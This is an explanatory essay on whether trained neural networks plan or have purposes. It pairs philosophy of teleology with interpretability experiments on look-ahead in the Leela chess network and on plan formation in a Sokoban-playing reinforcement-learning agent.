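# Internal planning and purpose in trained neural networks

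## Explaining the present by the future, and how a trained network computes

A neural network plans internally when it uses an internal state that stands for something it has not yet produced. (A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by running through examples.) In a network that plays chess, the state might stand for a move two turns away; in one that writes verse, it might stand for the word that will end a line not yet begun. Such a state is a *represented future*, and the later move or word is its *target*. Researchers have looked for such states in several trained networks, found some, and altered them to see whether the network's present output changes. When it does, people may be inclined to say that the network made one move in order to make a later one, as they would say of a person. Whether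 that is literally true depends partly on the experiments and partly on what "in order to" means, which philosophers have long disputed.

### Ends and causes

The sentence "She left early to catch the train" explains her leaving by an event that comes after it. Philosophers call an explanation of something by the end it serves teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. In *Teleology*, the philosopher Matthew Tugby identifies phrases such as "in order to" and "for the sake of" as the usual signs of such an explanation, since they relate a means to an end. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a paper on how infants make sense of what people do, contrasts causal explanations, which cite a condition that came before the act, with teleological ones, which cite the outcome that follows it.

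Causes come before their effects, so catching the 8:15 train cannot cause someone to leave home at half past seven. The train may also be cancelled. She then never catches it, yet "to catch the train" explains her leaving early as well as it ever did. Pruss (2015) argues in *Final causation* that such cases count against the standard picture, in which the end itself explains the act. Preventing the end removes what was supposed to explain the act but leaves the act just as explicable. Tugby draws a milder lesson from a similar case. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and if no cutting ever happens, no future cutting can be acting on the present. The charge of backwards causation therefore fails, and a claim about what the knife is for is at least partly a claim about what it can do now. On either view, the explanation cannot owe its success to the later event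 actually happening.

The vocabulary used here comes from Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains that he recognised four kinds of answer to the question "why?", two of which matter here. The efficient cause is where a change comes from, and the final cause is what the change is for. When a sculptor casts a bronze statue, the efficient cause is the art of bronze-casting that the sculptor has mastered, and the final cause is the statue, for which the sculptor prepares the mould and melts the metal. Aristotle did not need the sculptor's beliefs and desires to explain the casting, so he could apply the same model to nature. He held that front teeth grow sharp for biting and back teeth broad for grinding. He argued that they regularly grow this way, that the arrangement regularly suits the animal, and that coincidence cannot explain a regularity.

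Darwin supplied an explanation that Aristotle's opponents had lacked. Natural selection accounts for the fit between teeth and diet without a designer or any influence from the future. Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether this eliminated teleology or gave it a sound basis, and the dispute continues. Most philosophers of biology since have tried to *naturalise* teleology by explaining purpose using only ordinary causes. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed four complaints that such an account has to avoid, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reproduces: talk of purposes seems to bring in a special life-force, to require backwards causation, to conflict (for both these reasons) with mechanistic explanation, and to attribute minds to things that have none.

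One response to these complaints appeals to the past. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Another response appeals to present organisation. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and two colleagues, founders of what became cybernetics, proposed that goal-directed behaviour in animals and machines is simply behaviour controlled by feedback, as in a thermostat. In later versions, a system had to reach the same outcome from different starting points and compensate for disturbances on the way. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) presses Israel Scheffler's old objection to this second approach. When a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching fits the hypothesis that it is after a bird as well as the hypothesis that it is after a mouse, so the objection is that the approach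 doesn't explain what makes the mouse its goal.

Presumably something in the cat stands for a mouse, and the traveller acts on her thought of the train, which she has before she leaves, so the cause comes before the action. This does not yet explain purpose in non-purposive terms, because the thought is itself an intention to catch the train. As Tugby points out about appeals to a designer's intentions, this only explains one teleological notion by another. A fuller explanation would have to say what the inner state is and how it works without using the word "for". That is very hard to do with a traveller or a cat. With a trained network, the candidate state is a list of numbers, and anyone with access to the network can copy the numbers, overwrite them and run the program again.

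Even if an account of this sort succeeded in laying out the mechanism in full, philosophers might disagree about whether it had explained purpose or shown that there was only ever mechanism. Ernest Nagel, an early advocate of reducing goals to mechanism, thought scientists were fully entitled to speak of goals but could in principle do without such talk. Tugby believes that the reductions fail and that directedness toward an end is a real property of some things.

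### From input to output

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It then revises these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at one position in the sequence and one layer are the *activations* there. In the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, with $h_\ell$ for the activations after layer $\ell$, each layer does two things:

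$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first step is *attention*, which moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes weights over the available positions (in a language model, that position and earlier ones) and adds a mixture of their information in proportion to those weights. The second step, the MLP ("multi-layer perceptron"), transforms the information at each position separately. Both steps add to the running total rather than replacing it, so a late layer can use something an early layer computed. The network uses the final activations at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

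A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to probabilities. The operations and the connections that carry results between them form a graph without loops, so no result feeds back into an earlier operation. Every activation therefore depends only on the input, the fixed parameters and activations already computed, even if it represents a word twenty tokens ahead.

To produce longer texts, a simple program around the network picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop passes through the text, since each output becomes part of the next input. Because attention reaches only backwards, adding a token leaves the activations at all earlier positions unchanged, and every later position can still draw on them. An early state can therefore affect a late word by two routes. Attention at the late position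 may take information directly from the early one, or the early state may influence the words in between, which then constrain the late word. Both routes matter for a case such as the one that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes, where a state for "rabbit" is present at the line break before the line that ends on that word.

A chess network can be simpler in this respect. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines its network with a search program that tries out continuations, but the paper examines the network alone. The network takes in one board and gives a probability for each legal move. It too is a transformer, with 15 layers, and the 64 squares of the board take the place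 of tokens. Attention runs between squares in every direction, since no square comes before another. The network also has no token-by-token loop. It computes one move, then receives the board after the opponent's reply as a fresh input. Any representation of a move two turns ahead must therefore form and take effect within a single pass, without written intermediate steps.

### Information that is present and information that is used

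Nobody can tell what a list of activations stands for by looking at it. The cheapest way to find out is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to recover some piece of information from activations. To test for a future chess move, say, they run the network on many boards, record the activations $h$ at some layer, label each record with the move that turns out to be best two turns later, and fit

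$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts well on boards it has not met before, the information was there to find.

Reading a good chess move from a network's activations with a probe doesn't by itself show that the network worked out the move. A powerful enough probe might work it out itself from activations that only record where the pieces stand. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by checking how well the same kind of probe can learn arbitrary labels. But even a simple probe that passes this check doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this the disconnect between the probe and the original model. Researchers fit the probe afterwards, and the network would compute the same thing without it.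 Philosophers have adopted this point. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) grants that probing can show that information is present, but denies that it can show that the network uses it.

Experiments have found this gap in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image-processing transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count with high accuracy from the positions covering the objects, yet replacing the activations there did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count in them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model judging statements true or false, where many of the components that a probe relied on most had little effect on the model's answer.

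A probe that predicts a later word from an earlier activation may have detected a representation of that word, or only the circumstances that lead to it. This ambiguity should worry us more than usual when the thing supposedly represented is in the future. The future follows from the present, so almost anything in the present is some evidence about what comes next. For example, a person can forecast rain well from dark clouds, even though the clouds contain no forecast.

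To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In *activation patching*, they take two inputs that differ in some detail, for instance a chess position and the same position with one pawn moved. They run the network on the altered input and save the activation at one place, such as one square at layer 10. Then they run it on the original input, replace the activation at that place with the saved one, and let the rest of the pass continue normally. If the output changes, it depended on something that the original activation carried and the replacement did not.

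Jenner and colleagues measure the change in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. One of their interventions lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average. If the network gave the correct move a probability of 50% beforehand, the log odds were 0. After patching they are −1.88, so the odds are $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.153$ to 1, and the probability is $0.153/1.153$, or about 13%. The same shift lowers a more confident prediction by less, from 90% to about 58%, or from 99% to about 94%. The advantage of using log odds is that equal shifts count equally, whatever the starting probability.

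Patching can detect only what differs between the two inputs, so a badly chosen pair can miss the mechanism altogether. A null result is weak evidence that an activation doesn't matter, because networks often carry the same information in several places, and the other copies may compensate. A positive result shows that an activation matters, but not what it represents. It therefore helps to use a probe and a patch on the same activations, as the counting experiments did, and to give most weight to cases where the two agree.

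*Steering* is a blunter intervention. Researchers add a chosen direction $v$ to an activation, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and check whether the output changes as expected. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on one kind of input minus the average on another. Steering can show that a direction is able to influence the output, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may affect several things at once, or may produce its result through a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use. Patching is somewhat safer in this respect because it inserts activations that the network produced on a real input.

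Steering and patching both require choosing which parts of an activation to change. Single neurons, the network's smallest computing units, make poor targets because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, directions in activation space that tend to be active for one recognisable concept. One way to find them is to train a *transcoder*, a substitute for the MLP step that must reproduce the MLP's output from its input while keeping nearly all of its own units at zero. With so few active at a time, many units correspond to something a person can name, and researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can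 then trace which features feed into which on a given text.

The method is easier to follow in an example that does not involve the future. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The tracing suggested an intermediate step, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the labels were not just wishful interpretation, because it is hard to see why the swap would produce California's capital unless those features were doing roughly what their labels describe.

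The intervention was necessary because the transcoder only approximates the original MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. They can correct the error for any single text by adding terms, but these terms have no interpretation, and the method takes the attention weights as given. A traced diagram is therefore a hypothesis about the original network. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successful ones.

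Discussions of planning in networks tend to combine two questions. The first is whether trained networks represent future outcomes in states that shape what they do now, which researchers can test in particular networks with probes and interventions. The second is whether a network that does this thereby has a purpose. Patching experiments can't settle the second question, because people who agree on every result could still disagree about the answer. Familiar cases also seem to show that a system can have a goal without representing the future, or represent the future without having a goal. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees, and Tugby is willing to call it goal-directed, though nothing in it represents a future temperature. A computer model of the weather represents tomorrow's rain and uses it to calculate the next day's weather, but nobody supposes that the model is aiming at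 rain. So either purpose requires more than a represented future that affects the present, or it requires less than most people suppose.

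## Look-ahead: future moves represented inside a chess network

A chess player can find a good move by recognising a pattern. A knight that attacks two pieces at once is usually well placed, so a player who has seen many such forks can pick the move from the look of the board without considering what happens next. A player can also choose by *look-ahead*, which means using representations of future moves to choose the present one. Search also requires comparing several lines of play, as a chess engine does when it tries many continuations and keeps the best. A player who follows a single line to checkmate and then plays its first move has looked ahead without searching.

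Pattern recognition and look-ahead can overlap in a chess network. The network might recognise a familiar arrangement of pieces and, as a result, represent a later move internally. This counts as look-ahead if the network's present choice depends on that representation, however it arose. An experimenter therefore has to show that the network represents a later move, rather than just something about the present board, and that it uses this representation to choose its present move.

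Jenner and colleagues tried to show both in Leela's 15-layer network, which has about 109 million parameters, running it without the engine's search program. A slightly smaller network from the same project has reached ratings above 2600 playing this way on the website Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best humans. Leela's developers train these networks to match the results of a search, but a network can match the results without following the same procedure. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) stresses that a newer Leela network only imitates the statistics that the search recorded.

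The network computes a move's score from the final activations at just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store *future* moves on the squares they involve, so they looked there.

### A knight sacrifice

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. "Move" here means one player's turn, so this line has three moves, though chess players would call it a mate in two. Judged by material alone, the first move is a blunder because it gives away a knight for nothing. It is good only because the rook can give checkmate two moves later.

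Jenner and colleagues wanted puzzles that a shallow rule of thumb would probably fail to solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line. They discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's moves in that line a probability above 10%. They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, and puzzles in which the opponent's reply was not fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

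The patching experiments required a second board for each puzzle. The researchers generated boards that differed from the original by one pawn added or removed, or one piece moved, and kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% while barely affecting the weaker network. The difference between the two boards therefore mattered for a subtle reason. They then patched one square and one layer at a time.

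In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, on the file where the rook will give mate. In the early layers, replacing the activations at h6 does the most damage because the two runs still differ little elsewhere. In the middle layers, h4 matters most, although White will not put a piece there until two turns later. In the late layers, g6 matters most because the score for the knight move depends directly on the activations there.

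The same sequence appears on average across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands. These maxima average 0.55. The comparison is demanding because it uses the most influential of some sixty squares in each puzzle.

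Information about the third move has to move from the square where it is stored to the square where it is used, such as from h4 to g6. Each layer computes 24 sets of attention weights in parallel, called *heads*, and patching one head at a time showed that L12H12, a head in layer 12, mattered more than any other. It has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move on the board to an earlier one. Within the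 network, the information still passes from an earlier layer to a later one.

So far this shows that h4 carries important information, some of which goes to g6. Another experiment suggests that this information is not just a fact about the present position, such as that h4 is weakly defended. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They reasoned that if a rook is going to land on h4, the network might use its rook heads to work out what a rook would do from there. To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in heads for the type of piece that would make that move, and they left open the connection to the square the piece would come from. They used only lines longer than three moves, so that the third move would have consequences to work out.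 In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other types of piece or blocking a random square had little effect. A general fact about h4 should not matter specifically in the heads for a piece that is not yet there.

The last piece of evidence is a probe. Its form copies the way L12H12 computes its weights. Given the square $t_1$ where the first move lands, the probe estimates the probability that the third move lands on square $y$:

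$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

$h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations at the two squares, $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned parameters, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from. On puzzles held out from training, the first probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. Like any probe, it may still have detected only the circumstances that make the move best. The result is convincing mainly because the probe succeeds on the squares that the interventions had already identified.

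Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a larger Leela network, using a different method. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they broke both the MLP and the attention steps into features and traced which of them affected a chosen move. One of their positions has the same winning idea, a knight to g6 followed by a rook to h4. They found a group of features at h4 for an attack by the rook, and a feature in the last layer that passed this information to g6. Unlike Jenner and colleagues' probe, these features were not trained to detect future moves. But this evidence comes from only one position, and the features only approximate the network's steps.

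Jenner and colleagues do not claim to describe the full algorithm. They chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't establish how much of Leela's ordinary play depends on it. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% before filtering. Most effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, and there the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. The researchers followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

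### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied how far ahead the effects reach in the same network. He sorted puzzles by which of their successive moves land on the same square. In the pattern 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In 123, all three moves land on different squares.

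The sorting showed that L12H12 is more specialised than the averages suggested. It matters most in pattern 112, especially when the line ends in checkmate. In pattern 123, patching any single head had little effect. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, seems to have a similar role in some longer lines, mostly those without checkmate.

Cruz also found effects from the fifth move of a line and, more faintly, from the seventh. (Counting starts with the present move, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move.) Probes recovered the seventh move's landing square with low accuracy, but did better than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square changed the output noticeably in most patterns, but hardly at all in some. The effects of the later moves depended on the same patterns as those of the third. For example, when a move followed a capture on the square just occupied, that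 move's square tended to matter, whether it was the third move or the fifth. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several distances rather than having learned a separate rule for each.

Without search, the network also does worse on longer mates. Lin and colleagues report that their larger network solved 97.0% of mate-in-two puzzles but only 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. This is consistent with look-ahead that weakens over longer lines, although long mates may also be harder for other reasons.

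The results for the opponent's moves are more puzzling, because a human who looks ahead has to consider the reply. Cruz's probes could find the second and fourth moves in the activations, yet patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to make a difference, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. The network may also take the reply into account in some way that patching one square cannot detect.

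To look for signs that the network compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good continuations, A and B, to which the network gave about equal probability. The first and third moves of the two lines landed on four different squares. Disrupting line B by patching the square of its *third* move often raised the odds of A's *first* move, and the reverse also held. So the later part of each line appears to support that line's first move.

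This is evidence that the network represents more than one future, but it doesn't show that the network searches. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move tends to raise the probability of A's. The network could therefore compute the two lines separately, with no interaction until the output. Lin and colleagues found something close to this in the larger network. They listed the 100 most influential features for each of the two leading moves in a position, and on average only about 7% of the combined list was common to both. A search program uses what it learns about one line to decide which line to examine next, and neither study shows the network doing this.

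Cruz concedes that he cannot definitively tell "true planning" from "sophisticated pattern matching". The mechanism's dependence on particular patterns of squares gives some support to pattern matching, and it counts against the idea that Leela has a general procedure for working through any position. But a narrow mechanism is still look-ahead in the sense used here if it represents later moves and the present move depends on them.

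### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that Leela failed because they saw no reason to expect it to represent the best line in them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined the failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised late 2026) and found that Leela does represent the best line in many of them.

They used the *logit lens*, which switches off the contributions of all layers after a given one and passes the activations to the network's usual output step. This gives the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. These moves get better with depth, and the largest gains come late. In a tournament between the layers, layer 10 earned a rating of 1082, layer 13 earned 1670, and the full network, which ends at layer 14 (counting from 0), earned 2268. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*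 (2026) reports a related pattern in another chess network, where stronger play draws on deeper layers. But using more layers isn't the same as foreseeing more moves, since late layers may do many other things.

In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten* puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that the network solved. In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen and force mate on the next turn. The table shows the probabilities of this move and the network's final choice, a quiet queen retreat to c8.

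| Move | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1, forcing mate | 59.3% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the intermediate layers had found the right move merely by luck or through a crude bias toward captures and checks. The square of the third move again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the special weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Using a threshold based on patching random squares, they judged look-ahead to be present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. The mechanism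 is somewhat weaker in these puzzles than in solved ones, but it clearly still operates.

A general tendency towards safe play seems to displace the solution. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured this tendency using handwritten formulas from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, which score features of a position such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each score on average. The late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attack.

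To counter this tendency, they used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in activation space that most increases the weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. The network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles after this change. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, as it gained 519 puzzles and lost 129. Pushing the activations in random directions had much less effect.

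The 71.7% may overstate how many solutions the steering recovered, because puzzles tend to reward aggression, and a more aggressive network will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that the network had not solved at *any* layer, where there was no earlier solution to recover. But it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, nearly twice the rate for the never-solved ones, and this difference is better evidence that it recovered solutions the network had already computed. Lin and colleagues report a finding that also supports this. Their larger network missed an immediate checkmate, giving it a probability of 28.8%. When they removed a feature marking one of the player's own defensive pawns, the probability rose to 90.6%.

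Besides its move probabilities, the network has a second output, the *value head*, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Sandmann and colleagues tested the value head on the forgotten puzzles by playing each move and giving the network the resulting board as a new input. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. On the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%, so it misses the win as well. After the correct move, the average is 75.6%. The network can therefore recognise the win once it is one move closer, but the 97.0% figure doesn't show that the value head had already found the win in the puzzle position.

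The training objective doesn't explain the failure either. Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets, and it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. They think the network learned caution from ordinary games, where it usually helps, and also applies it in rare positions where it doesn't.

### Representing a future and being governed by it

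A network can represent a future that doesn't govern its output. A represented future governs an output when the network produces that output because of the representation, and would have produced a different one without it. Suppose a chess player sees a winning queen sacrifice and works out the mate that follows, but makes a safe move because giving up a queen feels reckless. She represented the mate, but she didn't make the safe move in order to deliver it. The forgotten puzzles are a similar case, though feelings play no part in them.

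A representation can influence the output without determining it. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, zeroing the one weight in L12H12 lowers the final probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the representation of the mate was still affecting the output at the end of the pass. But the network would not have played the capture in either case.

The distinction also affects how much the original experiments establish. Log odds measure influence, and a large average fall in them need not change the chosen move. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues classed as solved, the median probability of the correct move was 79.5%. A fall of 1.88 in log odds would reduce that to about 37%, which may well still be the highest on the board. The network gives the correct move a lower probability than this median in many puzzles, and the effects vary widely, so patching the third move's square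 presumably changes the chosen move in some of them, though the average doesn't show how many.

Sandmann and colleagues come closer to directly measuring whether the represented third move governs the network's choice, though at the second-to-last layer instead of the output. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at that layer. When they cut the weight in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first's, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of cases. Cutting the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised this to 44.4%, whereas cutting the strongest other weight in each of the two heads displaced the move in only 7.5%. In a good share of these puzzles, the represented third move therefore governed the network's leading choice until the final layer replaced that choice. The true share may be higher,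 because the same information can reach the first move's square by other paths.

The statement "It gave up the knight in order to mate with the rook" means that the network chose the knight move because of the mate. Finding the rook move in the activations isn't enough to establish this, and neither is showing that the rook move's representation had some effect. Researchers have to test the reason for the choice position by position.

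## Planning: forming, judging and revising a plan in Sokoban

The chess network represents later moves and uses them to choose the present one, but no experiment has shown it considering a line of play, finding a fault in it and switching to another. Many people would want to see that before they called it planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a standard of this stricter kind. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and they say that an agent (a program that acts in some environment) is planning if it meets three conditions:

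1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. They influence what it does.

A network that represented a single sequence of moves and always acted on it would be looking ahead, but it would not be planning by this standard, because it would never evaluate the sequence. Researchers usually also require a planner to have an explicit model of its environment that it uses to predict where its actions would lead. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and require only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions in some way.

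### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into an unmarked corner is stuck there and the level is lost. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Pushing a box onto a marked square looks like progress, but it can make the level unsolvable by blocking the corridor to another box. Spotting this mistake requires working out what must be done in the rest of the level.

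Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the type of network that Bush and colleagues studied, the DRC ("Deep Repeated ConvLSTM"). It learns by reinforcement: it plays, and the game pays it rewards. In the version that Bush and colleagues trained, a box pushed onto a marked square earns 1 point, a box pushed off one costs 1, finishing the level earns 10, and every step costs 0.01. At each step $t$ the network outputs a probability $\pi_\theta(a)$ for each action $a$, along with an estimate $v_t$ of the reward still to come. After it takes action $a_t$, training moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

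$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

where $g_t$ is roughly the reward that followed. If this was more than the network had estimated, the action becomes more likely in similar situations, and if it was less, the action becomes less likely. Such training is *model-free*, because nothing in it asks the network to predict what the board will look like after a move. Nor does a search program try out moves on its behalf. If a DRC network plans, it learned to do so because that earned reward.

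The network's activations have the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its neighbours, plus a summary of the whole board, and it applies the same weights to every square. The network runs through the three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a *tick*. It keeps its activations between moves, so, unlike the chess network, it can continue an unfinished plan.

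Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach to planning, asking whether the network behaved as a planner should, whatever went on inside it. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained with four. They also forced the agent to stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute on the same board. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A planner should behave this way, but a network with a large stock of learned rules of thumb might too, especially if it needed several ticks to apply them all.

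### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC network that solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it would store its plans square by square, using two concepts. These are the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each concept gives every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never.

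Their simplest probe reads the 32 activations at one square and picks a label for that square. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, giving it only the contents of that square. Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy by always giving that answer. They therefore used the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$. For the label "left", for example, $P$ is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of true lefts that it finds. The table shows the range of F1 scores across the four directions, using activations from the network's second layer.

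| Concept | Network, one square | Board, one square | Network, 3×3 squares | Board, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

The probe's low scores on the board show that it isn't computing the routes itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) guards against the same problem by making its probe predict a whole plan at once, so that early guesses cannot help with later ones. Widening the view to nine squares helps the board probe much more than the network probe, which suggests that the network stores information about each square at that square.

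Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left on the next step and up on the one after. The probes they used read an entire layer and had 64 times as many parameters, yet did only modestly better than probes reading the board. The plan seems to be more like a map with arrows, which records where the agent and the boxes will go but not when.

### Plans that grow and change

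Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick, which let them follow a plan as it formed. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, often several at once, until they meet. In one level, the first arrows take a box down through a corridor to a nearby marked square. This short route can't work, because the box would block the corridor and the agent couldn't reach the side it needs to push from next. Over the following ticks, the arrows shift to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other levels, two boxes first have routes to the same marked square, and then one of the routes changes to lead to a different square.

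The researchers also changed the board during play. When they built a wall across a planned route, the network replaced the route with one that went around. The later cybernetic accounts required a goal-directed system to compensate for disturbances in this way. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of the five published examples and kept the old route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. It may therefore be better at dropping a failed plan than at finding a better one, but five hand-made levels are weak evidence.

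If the network builds its plans step by step, longer plans should take it longer. Bush and colleagues tested this with levels where a tempting move, pushing a box onto a marked square at the mouth of a corridor, cuts off another box at the far end. With a corridor of length 2, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. At length 10 it needed two idle steps to reach that rate, and at length 14 it needed three. The probes suggest that longer corridors take more time because the route grows backward from the far end, and the plan for the first box changes once the route reaches the mouth.

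During idle steps on ordinary levels, the decoded plans also came to match the agent's later actions more closely. This doesn't show that the plans became better solutions, since the plans of a network settling on a bad solution would also match better. But across training checkpoints, networks began to solve more levels with extra time at about the stage when the probes began to score well. Many things improve together during training, so this is only supporting evidence.

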